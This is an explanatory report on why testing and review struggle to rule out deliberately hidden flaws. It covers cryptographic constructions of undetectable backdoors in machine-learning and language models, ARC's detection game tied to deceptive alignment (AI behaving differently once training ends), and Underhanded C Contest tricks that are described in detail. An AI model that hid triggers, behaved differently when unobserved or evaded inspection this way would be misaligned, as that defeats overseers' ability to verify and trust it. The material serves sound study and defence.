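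The true failure rate may be far below the bound. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such a bound out of caution can lead to worse decisions later. For example, a client might reject a new routine that passed 30,000 tests, because its failure rate could be 1 in 10,000, and keep an old one known to fail once in 11,000 uses, even though the new one is probably much better. Winkler and colleagues recommend combining the test results with other knowledge about the system. This matters most when nobody has seen a failure, because the test results alone then leave the failure rate very uncertain. After 30,000 tests without a failure, two standard ways of representing complete ignorance give different average estimates of the rate, about 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 60,000.

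Suppose somebody has planted a backdoor that opens on exactly one of the 2^64 possible eight-byte strings. A billion random tests have a probability of 10^9 / 2^64, or about 5 in 100 billion, of hitting it. If they all miss, the rule of three still correctly bounds the share of strings that open the backdoor at 3 in a billion. But this bound is useless to the client, because an attacker who knows the string will type that string, not random ones.

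The accidental faults that cause failures most often tend to show up in testing and get repaired first (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*). The remaining ones can be extremely rare. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. An honest maker can leave many such faults in place without users ever noticing, but a maker who plants a backdoor can make it just as rare in ordinary use and still trigger it at will.

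A checker who can see the code has an advantage, because testing tools can list the lines that no test has run. In the login routine, that list would include the line that accepts "open-7731". But the maker can anticipate this too, and put the flaw in a line that runs at every login and misbehaves only for one particular value. Cryptographers have constructed flaws that no feasible inspection can find.

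A maker also benefits from knowing which parts a reviewer reads. Suppose a program has 100 files of equal size, and the reviewer has time to read 20 and finds every flaw in the files they read. An accidental flaw that is equally likely to be in any file has a 20% chance of being found. If the maker knows that the reviewer always reads the same 20 files, those for login and payment, the maker can plant a flaw in another file, and the chance of finding it is zero. The reviewer can bring the chance back to 20% by choosing the files at random and not telling anyone in advance.

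*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) describes an extreme version of this advantage. If someone claims to have a verifier that correctly judges every AI model as aligned or misaligned, an opponent could build a model that runs a copy of the verifier on itself and then behaves contrary to the verdict. Nobody has to accept such a strange model, just as nobody has to accept the login routine that searches for prime numbers. But a maker who has a copy of the checking tool can use the much simpler method of trying disguises until one passes.

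### When one miss is too many

For most software, a check that catches nine out of ten faults is a good one. If a program had 100 small bugs that each wasted an hour a year, removing 90 of them would save 90 hours a year. If the program instead had a single backdoor that opened every account, a check with the same detection rate would have a one in ten chance of missing it and leaving every account exposed.

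This problem also arises without a malicious maker, when an accidental fault could kill people, so engineers who build aircraft and nuclear power stations have studied it for decades. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

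Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testing would take to establish such a rate. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It fails once in about 10 billion hours on average, so testers running a single copy would wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years. Test budgets for such systems rarely allow more than ten copies, and a reliable statistical result would take even more testing.

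Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result from a different starting point. Suppose that a program has run for *t₀* hours without failure, that its failure rate is constant, and that the tester has no other information about it. On their way of representing complete ignorance, the probability that it survives another *t* hours is:

*t₀* / (*t₀* + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 hours and a 10% chance of surviving another 9,000. Its chance of surviving a billion hours is one in a million. For an even chance of surviving a billion more hours, testers would first have to see it run for a billion hours without failure.

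A feasible test adds so little confidence in a program that the tester must have nearly all of it before the test starts. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, a tester can run a program for only 1,000 hours but wants to conclude that it has an even chance of surviving a million. The tester essentially has to believe this already. A record of good work by the same team helps somewhat, but not enough. If a team's methods have succeeded in all eight earlier projects, and nothing else is known about them, the expected chance of success in the ninth is (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90%. That leaves a 10% chance of missing the target, which is large when the requirement is one failure in a billion hours.

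Repairing the faults that tests reveal does not solve the problem either. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which programmers removed the bugs from a program one at a time. The program failed on 98% of inputs after one bug was removed and on fewer than 1 in 1,000 after six were removed. Assuming that the improvement would continue at the same pace, they estimated that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to make the program reliable enough for a critical flight system. The last of these bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs in the experiment, the time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

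These figures depend on the kind of system. Flight software handles ten or more inputs every second and could fail on any of them. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received one input a day, and each test took a tenth of a second, testing for the same requirement would take about 1.3 years. Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) argues that people can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

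Faster computers now let testers simulate far more hours of operation than they could in the 1990s. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back after 20 years and found their basic message still valid. They wrote that as the number of tests becomes less of a limit, other doubts become more important. For instance, the equipment that runs the tests may be faulty, or the program that judges the answers may accept wrong ones. They also denied setting a fixed limit on what anyone can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

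So establishing a low failure rate for a complex, fast system often requires far more tests than anyone can run, but the argument does not prove that testing can never establish one.

Engineers have also tried having several teams write the same program separately, then running all the versions and taking the majority answer. Suppose each of three versions fails on one input in a million. If their failures are independent, two versions fail on the same input about three times in a trillion. At one input per second, the chance of failure in an hour is about one in 100 million. But according to Butler and Finelli, without the assumption of independence the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

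Littlewood and Strigini cite an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether different versions of a program fail independently. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs. The average version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000, and versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini offer one explanation, which is that some inputs are harder than others. If one team gets an input wrong, that input is more likely to be a hard one, so the next team is more likely to get it wrong too. The extra versions still improved reliability in experiments of this kind, but by much less than multiplying the versions' failure probabilities would suggest.

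### How much a clean review is worth

Something similar happens when several people review a program. A flaw that one reviewer misses is likely to be hard to find, so the next reviewer may miss it too. How much this matters depends on how strongly a clean review indicates that the program has no flaws. One can calculate this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

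Suppose that 10% of the programs a company receives contain a hidden flaw. Its reviewer has a detection rate of 50%, meaning that they flag half of the flawed programs, and a false alarm rate of 20%, meaning that they also flag a fifth of the sound ones. The reviewer reports that a particular program is clean. A flawed program gets this verdict 50% of the time and a sound one 80% of the time, so the probability that the program has a flaw is now:

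(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.05 / 0.77 ≈ 6.5%

For example, among 1,000 programs, 100 are flawed, and 50 of those pass the review. Of the 900 sound programs, 720 pass. So 50 of the 770 programs that pass are flawed, or about one in fifteen. Before the review it was one in ten, so the review reduces the risk by only about a third.

A second reviewer with the same rates now looks at the programs that passed. If this reviewer's mistakes are independent of the first one's, 25 flawed programs and 576 sound ones pass both reviews, and the risk falls to about 4.2%. If the two reviewers miss the same flaws, the result is very different:

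| Reviews passed | Flawed programs left (of 100) | Sound programs left (of 900) | Chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One | 50 | 720 | 6.5% |
| Two, with independent mistakes | 25 | 576 | 4.2% |
| Two, where the second finds 30% of what the first missed | 35 | 576 | 5.7% |
| Two, with identical verdicts | 50 | 720 | 6.5% |
| Two, with the same misses but independent false alarms | 50 | 576 | 8.0% |

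If the second reviewer always reaches the same verdict as the first, the company learns nothing from the second review. This could happen if both reviewers were copies of the same AI model. In the last row, the risk goes up after a second clean verdict because the second reviewer passes every flawed program that the first one missed, but still raises false alarms about some of the sound ones. A flawed program is therefore slightly more likely than a sound one to pass the second review.

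A clean verdict is reassuring only if the reviewer flags flawed programs more often than sound ones. A second reviewer's clean verdict adds reassurance only if they flag programs whose flaws the first reviewer missed more often than they flag sound ones. If they flag 20% of each, their clean verdict adds nothing.

Even when reviewers' mistakes are fully independent, additional reviews reduce the risk slowly. Each clean verdict multiplies the odds of a flaw by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, so it would take about ten in a row to cut the risk from 10% to 0.1%. Only about 11% of sound programs would get through ten such reviews without a false alarm, so the company would have to investigate or reject nearly all the good work it received.

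An alarm by itself raises the chance of a flaw only from 10% to about 22%, since the reviewer flags 50 flawed programs and 180 sound ones. It can still be worth investigating because, like a critic's report, it usually points to a line or input that somebody can test.

If a better reviewer had a detection rate of 90% and the same false alarm rate, one clean verdict would lower the risk from 10% to about 1.4%. But it is hard to know the detection rate for a particular kind of flaw. Researchers have measured detection rates for human and AI reviewers, but a rate measured on accidental bugs may not hold for planted flaws. If the company's reviewer catches half of the accidental flaws but only one in five of the planted ones, a clean verdict leaves the risk of a planted flaw unchanged.

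## Cryptographic proofs that a flaw can be hidden from any feasible inspection

Cryptographers have constructed backdoors in trained AI models and proved that no feasible inspection can detect them, as long as some widely trusted assumptions hold. These models consist mostly of large tables of numbers, called weights, rather than lines of code that a person can read. Every feasible inspection flags the altered models about as often as clean ones, so passing an inspection does not reduce the risk that a model has a backdoor.

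### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The bank can test the classifier on past applications that it withheld from the company, and a good result would be hard to fake. But the company could plant a backdoor and tell paying customers how to get a loan approved by changing a few unimportant digits in the application, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

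Honest training produces a clean classifier, while the company's altered procedure produces a backdoored one, along with a secret key that the company uses to work out what to change in any given application. An inspector receives a classifier without knowing which procedure produced it, and either flags it or passes it. The backdoor is *undetectable* if every feasible method of inspection flags backdoored classifiers at practically the same rate as clean ones.

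"Feasible" and "practically zero" have exact meanings. Each construction has a size *n*, which the maker can increase, for instance by using longer keys. A method is feasible if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. The difference between the two rates is practically zero if, as *n* grows, it eventually falls below each of the fractions 1/*n*, 1/*n*², 1/*n*³ and so on. A search that takes billions of years might therefore still find the backdoor. The definition also provides no guarantee for any particular small model, so somebody has to work out how long the best known attack on that model would take.

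The strength of the guarantee depends on what the inspector can see. In *black-box* inspection, the inspector can only try inputs and look at the outputs, as the bank does with its past applications. In *white-box* inspection, the inspector has the full description of the model, including every weight. A backdoor that survives white-box inspection is much more worrying, because even full access to the model would not help the bank find it.

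### A trigger that only the key holder can produce

The black-box construction of Goldwasser and colleagues uses a digital signature, the method by which software companies prove that an update comes from them. A signer has two keys. The secret key produces signatures, and the public key lets anyone check whether a signature belongs to a given message. Someone who has only the public key cannot feasibly forge a signature, even after seeing many genuine ones. For the loan classifier, the construction works as follows:

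1. The company trains an ordinary classifier and generates a pair of keys.
2. It adds a second part to the classifier, which contains the public key. This part treats some digits of each application as a message and some unimportant digits as a signature.
3. If the signature is not valid, the ordinary decision stands. If it is valid, the second part overrides the decision.
4. For a paying customer, the company signs the message digits with its secret key and writes the signature into the unimportant digits.

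The backdoored classifier differs from the original only on applications that contain a valid signature. To find such an application without the secret key, a tester would have to forge a signature. Random testing would almost never hit a rare trigger, and here choosing tests cleverly doesn't help either.

Even someone who reads the loan classifier's code cannot produce the trigger, because the code reveals only the public key, whereas the login routine's code reveals the password "open-7731". A reader can still see that the classifier checks signatures and may well wonder why, so the construction is undetectable only in the black-box sense. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to disguise the signature check, but they suggest that a company might be able to, since some signature checks fit into a network only four layers deep.

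The construction works for any classifier and assumes only that *one-way functions* exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large primes, as in the debate about the 600-digit number, is probably an example. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but nearly all modern cryptography would fail without them.

The bank might try to damage the backdoor by training the classifier a little further on its own data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this can fail completely. Anyone can rewrite a neural network as one that is a layer deeper and gives the same outputs, but whose weights don't change at all under gradient descent, the standard training method. This result is more a warning than a practical way to hide a backdoor, because a bank that saw no weights change during training would have good reason to be suspicious.

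### Hiding a backdoor in random numbers

For the white-box case, the same paper covers a method called *random Fourier features*. It uses a simple network with one hidden layer. The weights of that layer are random numbers that never change, and training adjusts only the weights of the output. The network approves or rejects an input *x* according to the sign of this sum:

*w*₁ cos(2π(*g*₁·*x* + *b*₁)) + … + *w*ₘ cos(2π(*g*ₘ·*x* + *b*ₘ))

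Here *x* is a list of numbers describing the applicant, and each *g* is a list of random numbers of the same length. *g*·*x* means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The *b*'s are random shifts, and the *w*'s are the weights that training adjusts.

To plant the backdoor, the company first picks a secret list of numbers *k*, most of them zero. It then draws the *g*'s so that each *g*·*k* is very close to a whole number plus one half. When a customer adds *k* to their application, the number inside each pair of inner brackets rises by a whole number plus about a half, which shifts the cosine by about half a cycle and reverses its sign. For example, if the number rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the cosine changes from about 0.81 to about −0.81. Every term changes sign, so the sum does too, and a rejection becomes an approval.

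An inspector who knew *k* could immediately see that the *g*'s lie in thin parallel layers, which cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes", instead of a round cloud. But the layers are visible only from one direction among enormously many. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone with a feasible method for telling the altered numbers from unaltered ones could also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers, and newer encryption methods depend on that.

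The company runs the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Leike had this trick in mind when he listed exceptions to the claim that checking is easier. Even if the bank demanded a cryptographic proof that the company ran the training correctly, it would still receive the backdoor unless the proof also covered where the random numbers came from. Christiano's rule of sending back unclear work doesn't help much either. An honest network of this type contains the same kind of random numbers, so the bank would have to refuse all such networks.

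The construction has weaknesses as an attack. Anyone who sees one application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get *k*. A later paper, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), reports that a person without the key can also efficiently find misleading inputs that work better than the company's own. The backdoor would then give the company little that a skilled outsider couldn't get. Most networks in use also have many layers, and training changes their starting weights. It is not known whether the backdoor would survive this.

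Turning the theory into a working backdoor takes little work and no special tools. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the construction with numpy and scipy, free libraries that many science students use. They compared the weights and outputs of backdoored and clean models with standard statistical tests and found no detectable difference. These tests add little to the case for undetectability, which depends on a proof about lattices that they didn't try to reproduce.

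### Deeper and more realistic networks

Later papers extend the white-box result to other networks, each with some drawback. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) covers any neural network, however it was trained, if its maker *obfuscates* it before release. Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it behaves the same but nobody can understand it. An honest company might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data. The proof assumes one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation called *indistinguishability obfuscation*. If two programs of similar size behave identically on every input, this form makes their obfuscated versions impossible to tell apart in any feasible time.

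The backdoor built by Kalavasis and colleagues also avoids the weakness of the one in random Fourier features, because seeing altered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. They extend it to language models by hiding the trigger in ordinary-looking text, which requires a further assumption about hiding messages in text. They call their constructions "purely theoretical", and Bogdanov and colleagues say this kind of obfuscation is far from practical. A client can avoid the problem by refusing obfuscated networks, but may then have to do without models whose makers want to keep them secret.

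Bogdanov and colleagues obtain a guarantee that holds even against an inspector with unlimited computing power. They cover networks of any depth that meet three conditions:

- The first layer consists of fixed random weights that compress *n* input numbers into a smaller number *m*.
- The remaining layers never magnify or shrink differences between inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as the brightness values in a digital image.

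The maker of such a network can plant a secret list of numbers *z*. Adding *z* to any input changes the input considerably but barely changes the network's output. Software that compares the network's outputs to decide whether two images match would then match two quite different images. In a small demonstration, Bogdanov and colleagues altered a picture of an ankle boot. The network's output for the original picture was much closer to its output for the altered one than to its output for another picture of a boot.

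An inspector with unlimited computing power could find *z* by trying every possibility, but this would not reveal the backdoor, because honest networks of this type contain such lists too. The backdoored network is dangerous because its maker knows one of these lists, whereas nobody can feasibly find one in an honest network. An inspector therefore has nothing to look for in the weights. Bogdanov and colleagues prove undetectability without any unproven assumption. They assume that lattice problems are hard only to show that nobody else can find pairs of inputs that collide as closely.

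But the guarantee is weaker in another respect, because an inspector with unlimited computing power might do slightly better than chance. The largest possible gap between detection rate and false alarm rate shrinks only about as fast as the square root of *m*/*n*. If the first layer compresses *n* = 10,000 numbers into *m* = 100, that square root is 0.1, and the actual bound also includes constants and logarithms.

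*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) presents the construction closest to models in wide use. Choudhary and colleagues start with a trained image classifier, of the kind people download from public collections, and change the weights in its last layers. The changes follow a secret pattern that involves only a few of the inputs to each layer, and they cover this pattern with random noise. They assume that detecting such a pattern in noisy data, a problem known as *sparse PCA*, is infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues had already used this assumption for another type of network, one with a single hidden layer.

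Choudhary and colleagues tested the attack on three types of network and three sets of images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer more than 93% of the time with every network. Three existing detection tools did only slightly better than guessing, flagging backdoored and clean models at rates that differed by an average of 0.12. Further training on clean data only sometimes weakened the backdoor.

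The proof shows only that nobody can tell the backdoored classifier from a copy of the clean one with similar noise added to its weights. It doesn't cover an inspector who can compare the classifier's weights with the originals. The attack also lowered accuracy by about 1.5 to 8 percentage points, and a client who knew how well the classifier should perform might notice a drop at the upper end of that range.

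### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

All these inspectors have to judge a model before anyone uses it, but a client may only need to detect doctored inputs as they arrive. If the bank could recognise a doctored application, it could refuse that application and keep using the classifier. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, used a game between an attacker and a defender to study when such detection is possible. The models in the game are functions that output yes or no, and both players know which class of functions they come from, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.

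1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an original function from the class and decides how often each ordinary input occurs.
2. Chance picks the trigger from among the ordinary inputs.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give the opposite answer on the trigger, and it may differ from the original on at most a small share ε of ordinary inputs.
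4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives the original function with a random ordinary input, or the backdoored function with the trigger. The defender sees the function's complete description and has to say which case it is.

A defender who guesses wins half the time. The class is *defendable* if some method wins nearly always.

If the attacker could choose the trigger, defence would be impossible in general. They could take two functions that differ on a single input and call either one the original, so the defender could not tell which answer had been altered. In the game, the attacker must commit to the original function first and then insert a backdoor at a randomly chosen input. In a class of simple functions, this is often impossible without also changing many other answers.

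The *VC dimension* measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible combination of yes and no answers. Suppose the class consists of rules that approve everyone whose income is above some threshold. The class contains rules that approve or reject any single applicant, but no rule that approves the poorer of two applicants and rejects the richer, so its VC dimension is 1. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of weights, according to *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a plain-language account by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) of the work Christiano and colleagues did there.

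A defender with unlimited computing time can nearly always win if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. The defender uses the function they received to label random inputs, trains a new function on these labels, and repeats this many times with fresh inputs. The defender then runs the new functions on the input in question and raises the alarm if the majority output differs from that of the function they received.

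Suppose the VC dimension is 100 and the backdoored function differs from the original on one input in a million. If each new function is trained on about 200,000 inputs, the chance that its training data includes an altered answer is at most 20%. Most of the new functions are therefore trained only on the original's answers, and they usually predict the original's answer on the trigger correctly. With enough votes, the defender's chance of error is provably no more than about 0.15%.

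The best possible learning method takes far too long to run, but any class that a computer can learn in feasible time also has a feasible defence. Defending is sometimes even easier than learning. A decision tree, for example, reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. It takes many questions to single out very few inputs, so the defender can count the questions that lead to the answer and raise the alarm if there are too many. If all inputs are equally likely and the tree has 1,000 endpoints, a random input has at most about a 0.1% chance of going through 20 or more questions.

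But the defence fails for a very broad class, *polynomial-size circuits*. These are networks of simple logic gates in which the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length, and they can express essentially anything that a neural network can. Christiano and colleagues proved that no feasible method defends this class, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation. The attacker proceeds as follows:

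1. The original is an obfuscated *pseudorandom function*, whose answers look like coin tosses to anyone without its secret key.
2. After learning the trigger, the attacker makes a damaged copy of the key. It gives the right answer on every other input but no usable information about the right answer on the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a new function from the damaged key, writes in the wrong answer for the trigger, and obfuscates the result.

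To see why the defender cannot notice the flaw, suppose the attacker had written in the right answer for the trigger instead. The new function would behave exactly like the original, and obfuscation would make the two impossible to tell apart. The flawed function differs from this new one only in the answer written in for the trigger, and the damaged key doesn't reveal whether that answer is right. So even a defender who holds both the function and the trigger can do little better than guess whether the function is flawed.

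### Limits of the proofs

In each of these constructions, someone plants the backdoor deliberately, so the results do not imply that such backdoors arise on their own. ARC is interested in backdoors because of *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training and differently when it detects that training is over. ARC thinks ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as the obfuscated circuit. But it takes seriously the possibility that a trained network could hide a trigger in a looser sense, because researchers still understand little about how such networks work.

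The positive results may not carry over to deceptive alignment either. The trigger would depend on how the system tells training from real use, rather than being chosen at random. If a defender trains new models to vote on the answer, they might all have the same problem. However, a developer can observe the whole training process, unlike the defender in the game. In the circuit construction, a defender with the undamaged key could easily spot the trigger, so ARC suggests that knowing how a model was produced might make detection feasible.

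It also doesn't follow that ordinary source code can hide a flaw as well as a network's weights can. The white-box constructions all rely on material that would look random or be unreadable even in an honest model, such as random weights or an obfuscated program. An honest login routine needs neither, and a client who found 10,000 unexplained numbers in one could reject it. Cryptographic software is an exception because it often needs random-looking numbers. In most other programs, someone who plants a flaw has to rely on reviewers overlooking or misreading it, and how often they do so has to be measured by experiment.

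### Removing a flaw without finding it

Even a backdoor that nobody can detect may be removable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Their approach builds on an older technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers up to some large limit, starting again from zero when it passes the limit. It gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add 30 and 45 safely, the user picks a random number, say 17, and asks the program for three results:

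1. 30 + 17, which is 47
2. 45 − 17, which is 28
3. 47 + 28, which is 75

All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats this with 101 different random numbers and takes the most common result, that result is right at least about 99% of the time. The user doesn't need to know which inputs the program gets wrong, or whether 30 + 45 is one of them.

A malicious maker can place the errors deliberately, so a client defending against backdoors has to choose its questions more carefully. Suppose the correct answers to a task follow a nearly straight-line rule, such as a price that rises by a fixed amount per square metre and per room. The client wants the price of one particular house, which the attacker may have targeted. The client asks the model about two random houses that lie on a straight line with that house, rather than about the house itself, and extends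 the line to get the price. It repeats this several times and takes the median. The client picks the houses so that each one, taken alone, looks like a random draw from all possible houses. A model that is accurate on average will therefore usually be right about them, whatever the attacker did to its answer for the targeted house.

The client needs to know that the model is accurate on average, which a few random tests can establish. For tasks of this kind, a functional check followed by the correction procedure gives the client the protection that an absence check was supposed to provide. The client doesn't have to trust the model or see its weights, but must be right that the correct answers follow a simple rule that the attacker cannot influence.

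This requirement severely limits the method. Goldwasser and her co-authors give procedures for tasks whose correct answers are close to a straight-line rule, a polynomial, or a function with a few dominant patterns, such as a shallow decision tree. In the basic procedure for straight-line rules, errors also grow roughly in proportion to the number of input features, so the model must be much more accurate than the client needs the final answers to be. It is unknown whether anything similar could work for a language model, and the paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that such techniques might one day protect real systems.

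The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues describes a simpler defence. The client adds random noise to several copies of each input and averages the model's answers, which cancels the effect of any backdoor that depends on very small changes to the input. The defence requires the correct answers to vary smoothly, so that the noise does little harm, and a limit on how much the attacker changes the input. An attacker who knows how much noise the client adds can design a backdoor that uses a larger change.

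## Contests in writing malicious code that looks innocent

Since 2004, programmers have competed to write underhanded code, which is source code that looks innocent but does something harmful. The contests have drawn more than 200 entries. Entrants had to hide flaws from people who could read every line, without the cover of unreadable weights or obfuscated programs. The entries provide good examples, but little evidence of how often such code would fool a reviewer.

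### From vote counting to the Underhanded C Contest

Shortly before the US presidential election of 2004, the programmer Daniel Horn announced a contest to write code that appears to count votes correctly but miscounts them. *Obfuscated Vote Counting Contest* (Horn, 2004) credits the idea to scandals over electronic voting and to the Obfuscated C Code Contest, which has the reverse goal of making programs in the language C as hard to understand as possible.

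*The Obfuscated V contest* (Horn, 2004) required entrants to write a program that reads a string of letters, such as K for Kerry and B for Bush, and prints each candidate's total, but favours one candidate. Entrants could choose a harder version, in which the program counted correctly until election day, 2 November. Those programs had to give the right totals when Horn ran them on 1 November. On election day, judges would read the code and pick the program that looked most correct, and it would win if it then miscounted.

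Scott Craver, an engineering professor at Binghamton University, entered a program with a variable named "l", a lower-case L, which looks like the digit 1 in many typefaces. On election day the variable took the value 104, so a line that seemed to add 1 to a total added 104 instead.

The next year Craver started the Underhanded C Contest, which ran from 2005 to 2009 and again from 2013 to 2015. In each contest, entrants had to write code that performed a simple task and hid a required harm. The code had to be as readable and straightforward as possible but do "something subtly evil", according to the announcement reproduced in *2005 Underhanded C Contest* (Shostack, 2005). Later tasks included losing an airline passenger's luggage and secretly warning the users of a social network that they were under surveillance.

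The Underhanded C Contest (2015) gave more points to short, readable programs and to triggers that an attacker could easily arrange but that rarely occurred by accident. It also gave points for flaws that would look like honest mistakes if discovered. Entrants had to explain the trick in a separate file so that the judges could read the code before learning how the trick worked.

### A redaction program that leaks

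The 2008 Underhanded C Contest asked for a program that blacks out rectangles in an image, as an office might do before releasing a scanned document, but secretly lets someone learn something about the covered part. Even a tiny leak counted, because an attacker might already know that the covered word is one of two and need only a hint to tell which.

Many of the more than 100 entrants either scrambled the covered pixels in a way that an attacker could reverse, or attached the original data to the end of the file, where many image viewers ignore it. Both methods could arouse suspicion, because someone reading the code may wonder why it scrambles pixels instead of erasing them, and somebody may notice that the file has grown.

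The winner, John Meacham, avoided both problems in 55 lines. His program works on a format that stores an image as text. Each pixel consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue, which usually run from 0 to 255. White is 255 255 255 and black is 0 0 0. In outline, the program does this:

```
for each character in the image data:
    if it is not a digit: copy it
    if it is a digit outside the rectangle: copy it
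    if it is a digit inside the rectangle: write "0"
```

Suppose the rectangle covers a white pixel, a black one and another white one:

```
before:  255 255 255   0 0 0   255 255 255
after:   000 000 000   0 0 0   000 000 000
```

An image viewer reads both 000 and 0 as zero, so it shows three black pixels. But anyone who opens the file in a text editor can see which numbers used to have three digits, and therefore which pixels were white. In a scan of black print on white paper, this is enough to recover the words. It still works if the ink was scanned as dark grey, say 40, because those numbers have two digits and the paper's have three. Less of a photograph can be recovered, because the reader learns only whether each number was below 10, between 10 and 99, or higher, which is at most about 1.6 of its 8 bits of information.

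The program passes the obvious functional checks. The rectangle is black on the screen, and software that reads its pixels finds only zeros. The rest of the picture is unchanged. The file also keeps its original size, so a tester looking for attached data would find none.

A reader who checks whether the program sets every covered pixel to zero will correctly conclude that it does. To catch the leak, the reader would have to check whether anything in the output file depends on what the rectangle covered. The line that writes a "0" for each digit fails this check, because the number of digits depends on the original pixel. "Black out the rectangle" is therefore only a partial specification. Requiring the output to be the same whatever the rectangle covered rules out this leak and most of the other tricks in the contest.

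A tester could check the stricter requirement by making two images that differ only inside the rectangle, redacting both and comparing the files. If the rectangle is white in one image and black in the other, the files will differ, which proves there is a leak. But if the tester chooses the grey values 150 and 200, the files will be identical and the test will miss the leak. To establish that nothing leaks, somebody has to reason about the code, for example by showing that it writes exactly one "0" for every covered number.

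Meacham also had an excuse for going through the file character by character. In a comment under Craver (2009), *2008 Winners*, he said that this got around a problem with a standard C function for reading text, and that a version without the leak would have been more complicated or buggy. He slightly overstated the difficulty, since his loop already detects where each number starts and would need only a small change to write one zero per number. But an honest programmer could easily have overlooked that change.

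Linus Åkesson took third place with a program that attaches the original image to the redacted one. Its formula for the storage needed per pixel lacks a pair of brackets, so the program sets aside three bytes per pixel when it reads the image but writes out six. The original lies directly after the redacted copy in memory, so the extra bytes contain the original. The formula also appears to handle images with finer colour, but the program fails completely on those. Craver drew a general principle from this: "make the common case evil, and the uncommon case wrong". A tester is unlikely to try the uncommon images, and the apparent support for them provides an innocent explanation for the odd calculation.

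### Faking a nuclear warhead

The 2015 task was based on a real problem in arms control: two countries agree to destroy nuclear warheads, and each sends inspectors to confirm that the other is destroying real ones. A scan of a warhead's gamma rays would show whether it contains material such as plutonium, but it would also reveal secrets about the weapon's design. The countries agree instead on a program that compares the scan with one from a reference warhead and reports only "yes" or "no". Entrants had to write the comparison so that the inspected country could get a "yes" for a fake, while the program still consistently rejected ordinary fakes.

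The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, helped design the task and paid for the $1,000 prize. According to its *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*, it did so because inspectors had several ways to gain confidence in hardware, such as picking devices at random, but there were no standards for writing or reviewing the software, and no consensus on how to develop software that both sides could trust. A malicious program could let a state take credit for disarming without doing so. The Register (2016) illustrated this with a country that presents 50 nuclear warheads and 900 ordinary ones. If the program outputs "yes" for all of them, everyone believes that the country has destroyed 950 nuclear weapons. The inspectors would have trouble noticing the error because the program's purpose is to keep the scans from them.

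*Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016) reports that about a third of the more than 40 entries used NaN ("not a number"), the special value a computer stores when a calculation has no defined result, such as zero divided by zero. Any test of whether NaN is smaller or larger than another value comes out false. A program that rejects a warhead only if its similarity score is below a threshold will therefore accept a warhead whose score is NaN. Most of these entries did not make the shortlist. Some needed far-fetched conditions to produce the NaN, and others divided without first checking for zero, which experienced C programmers tend to notice.

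Other entrants put the trigger outside the scan. In Stephen Oman's program, the host country sets the computer's clock back during the scan, so that the scan appears to end before it began. The program then divides by the negative duration, which makes all the measurements negative, so the comparison always succeeds. Inspection experts told Craver that they could not completely rule out such tampering because of the question of who has physical custody of the machines. The judges still preferred triggers in the warhead, which need no access to the computer.

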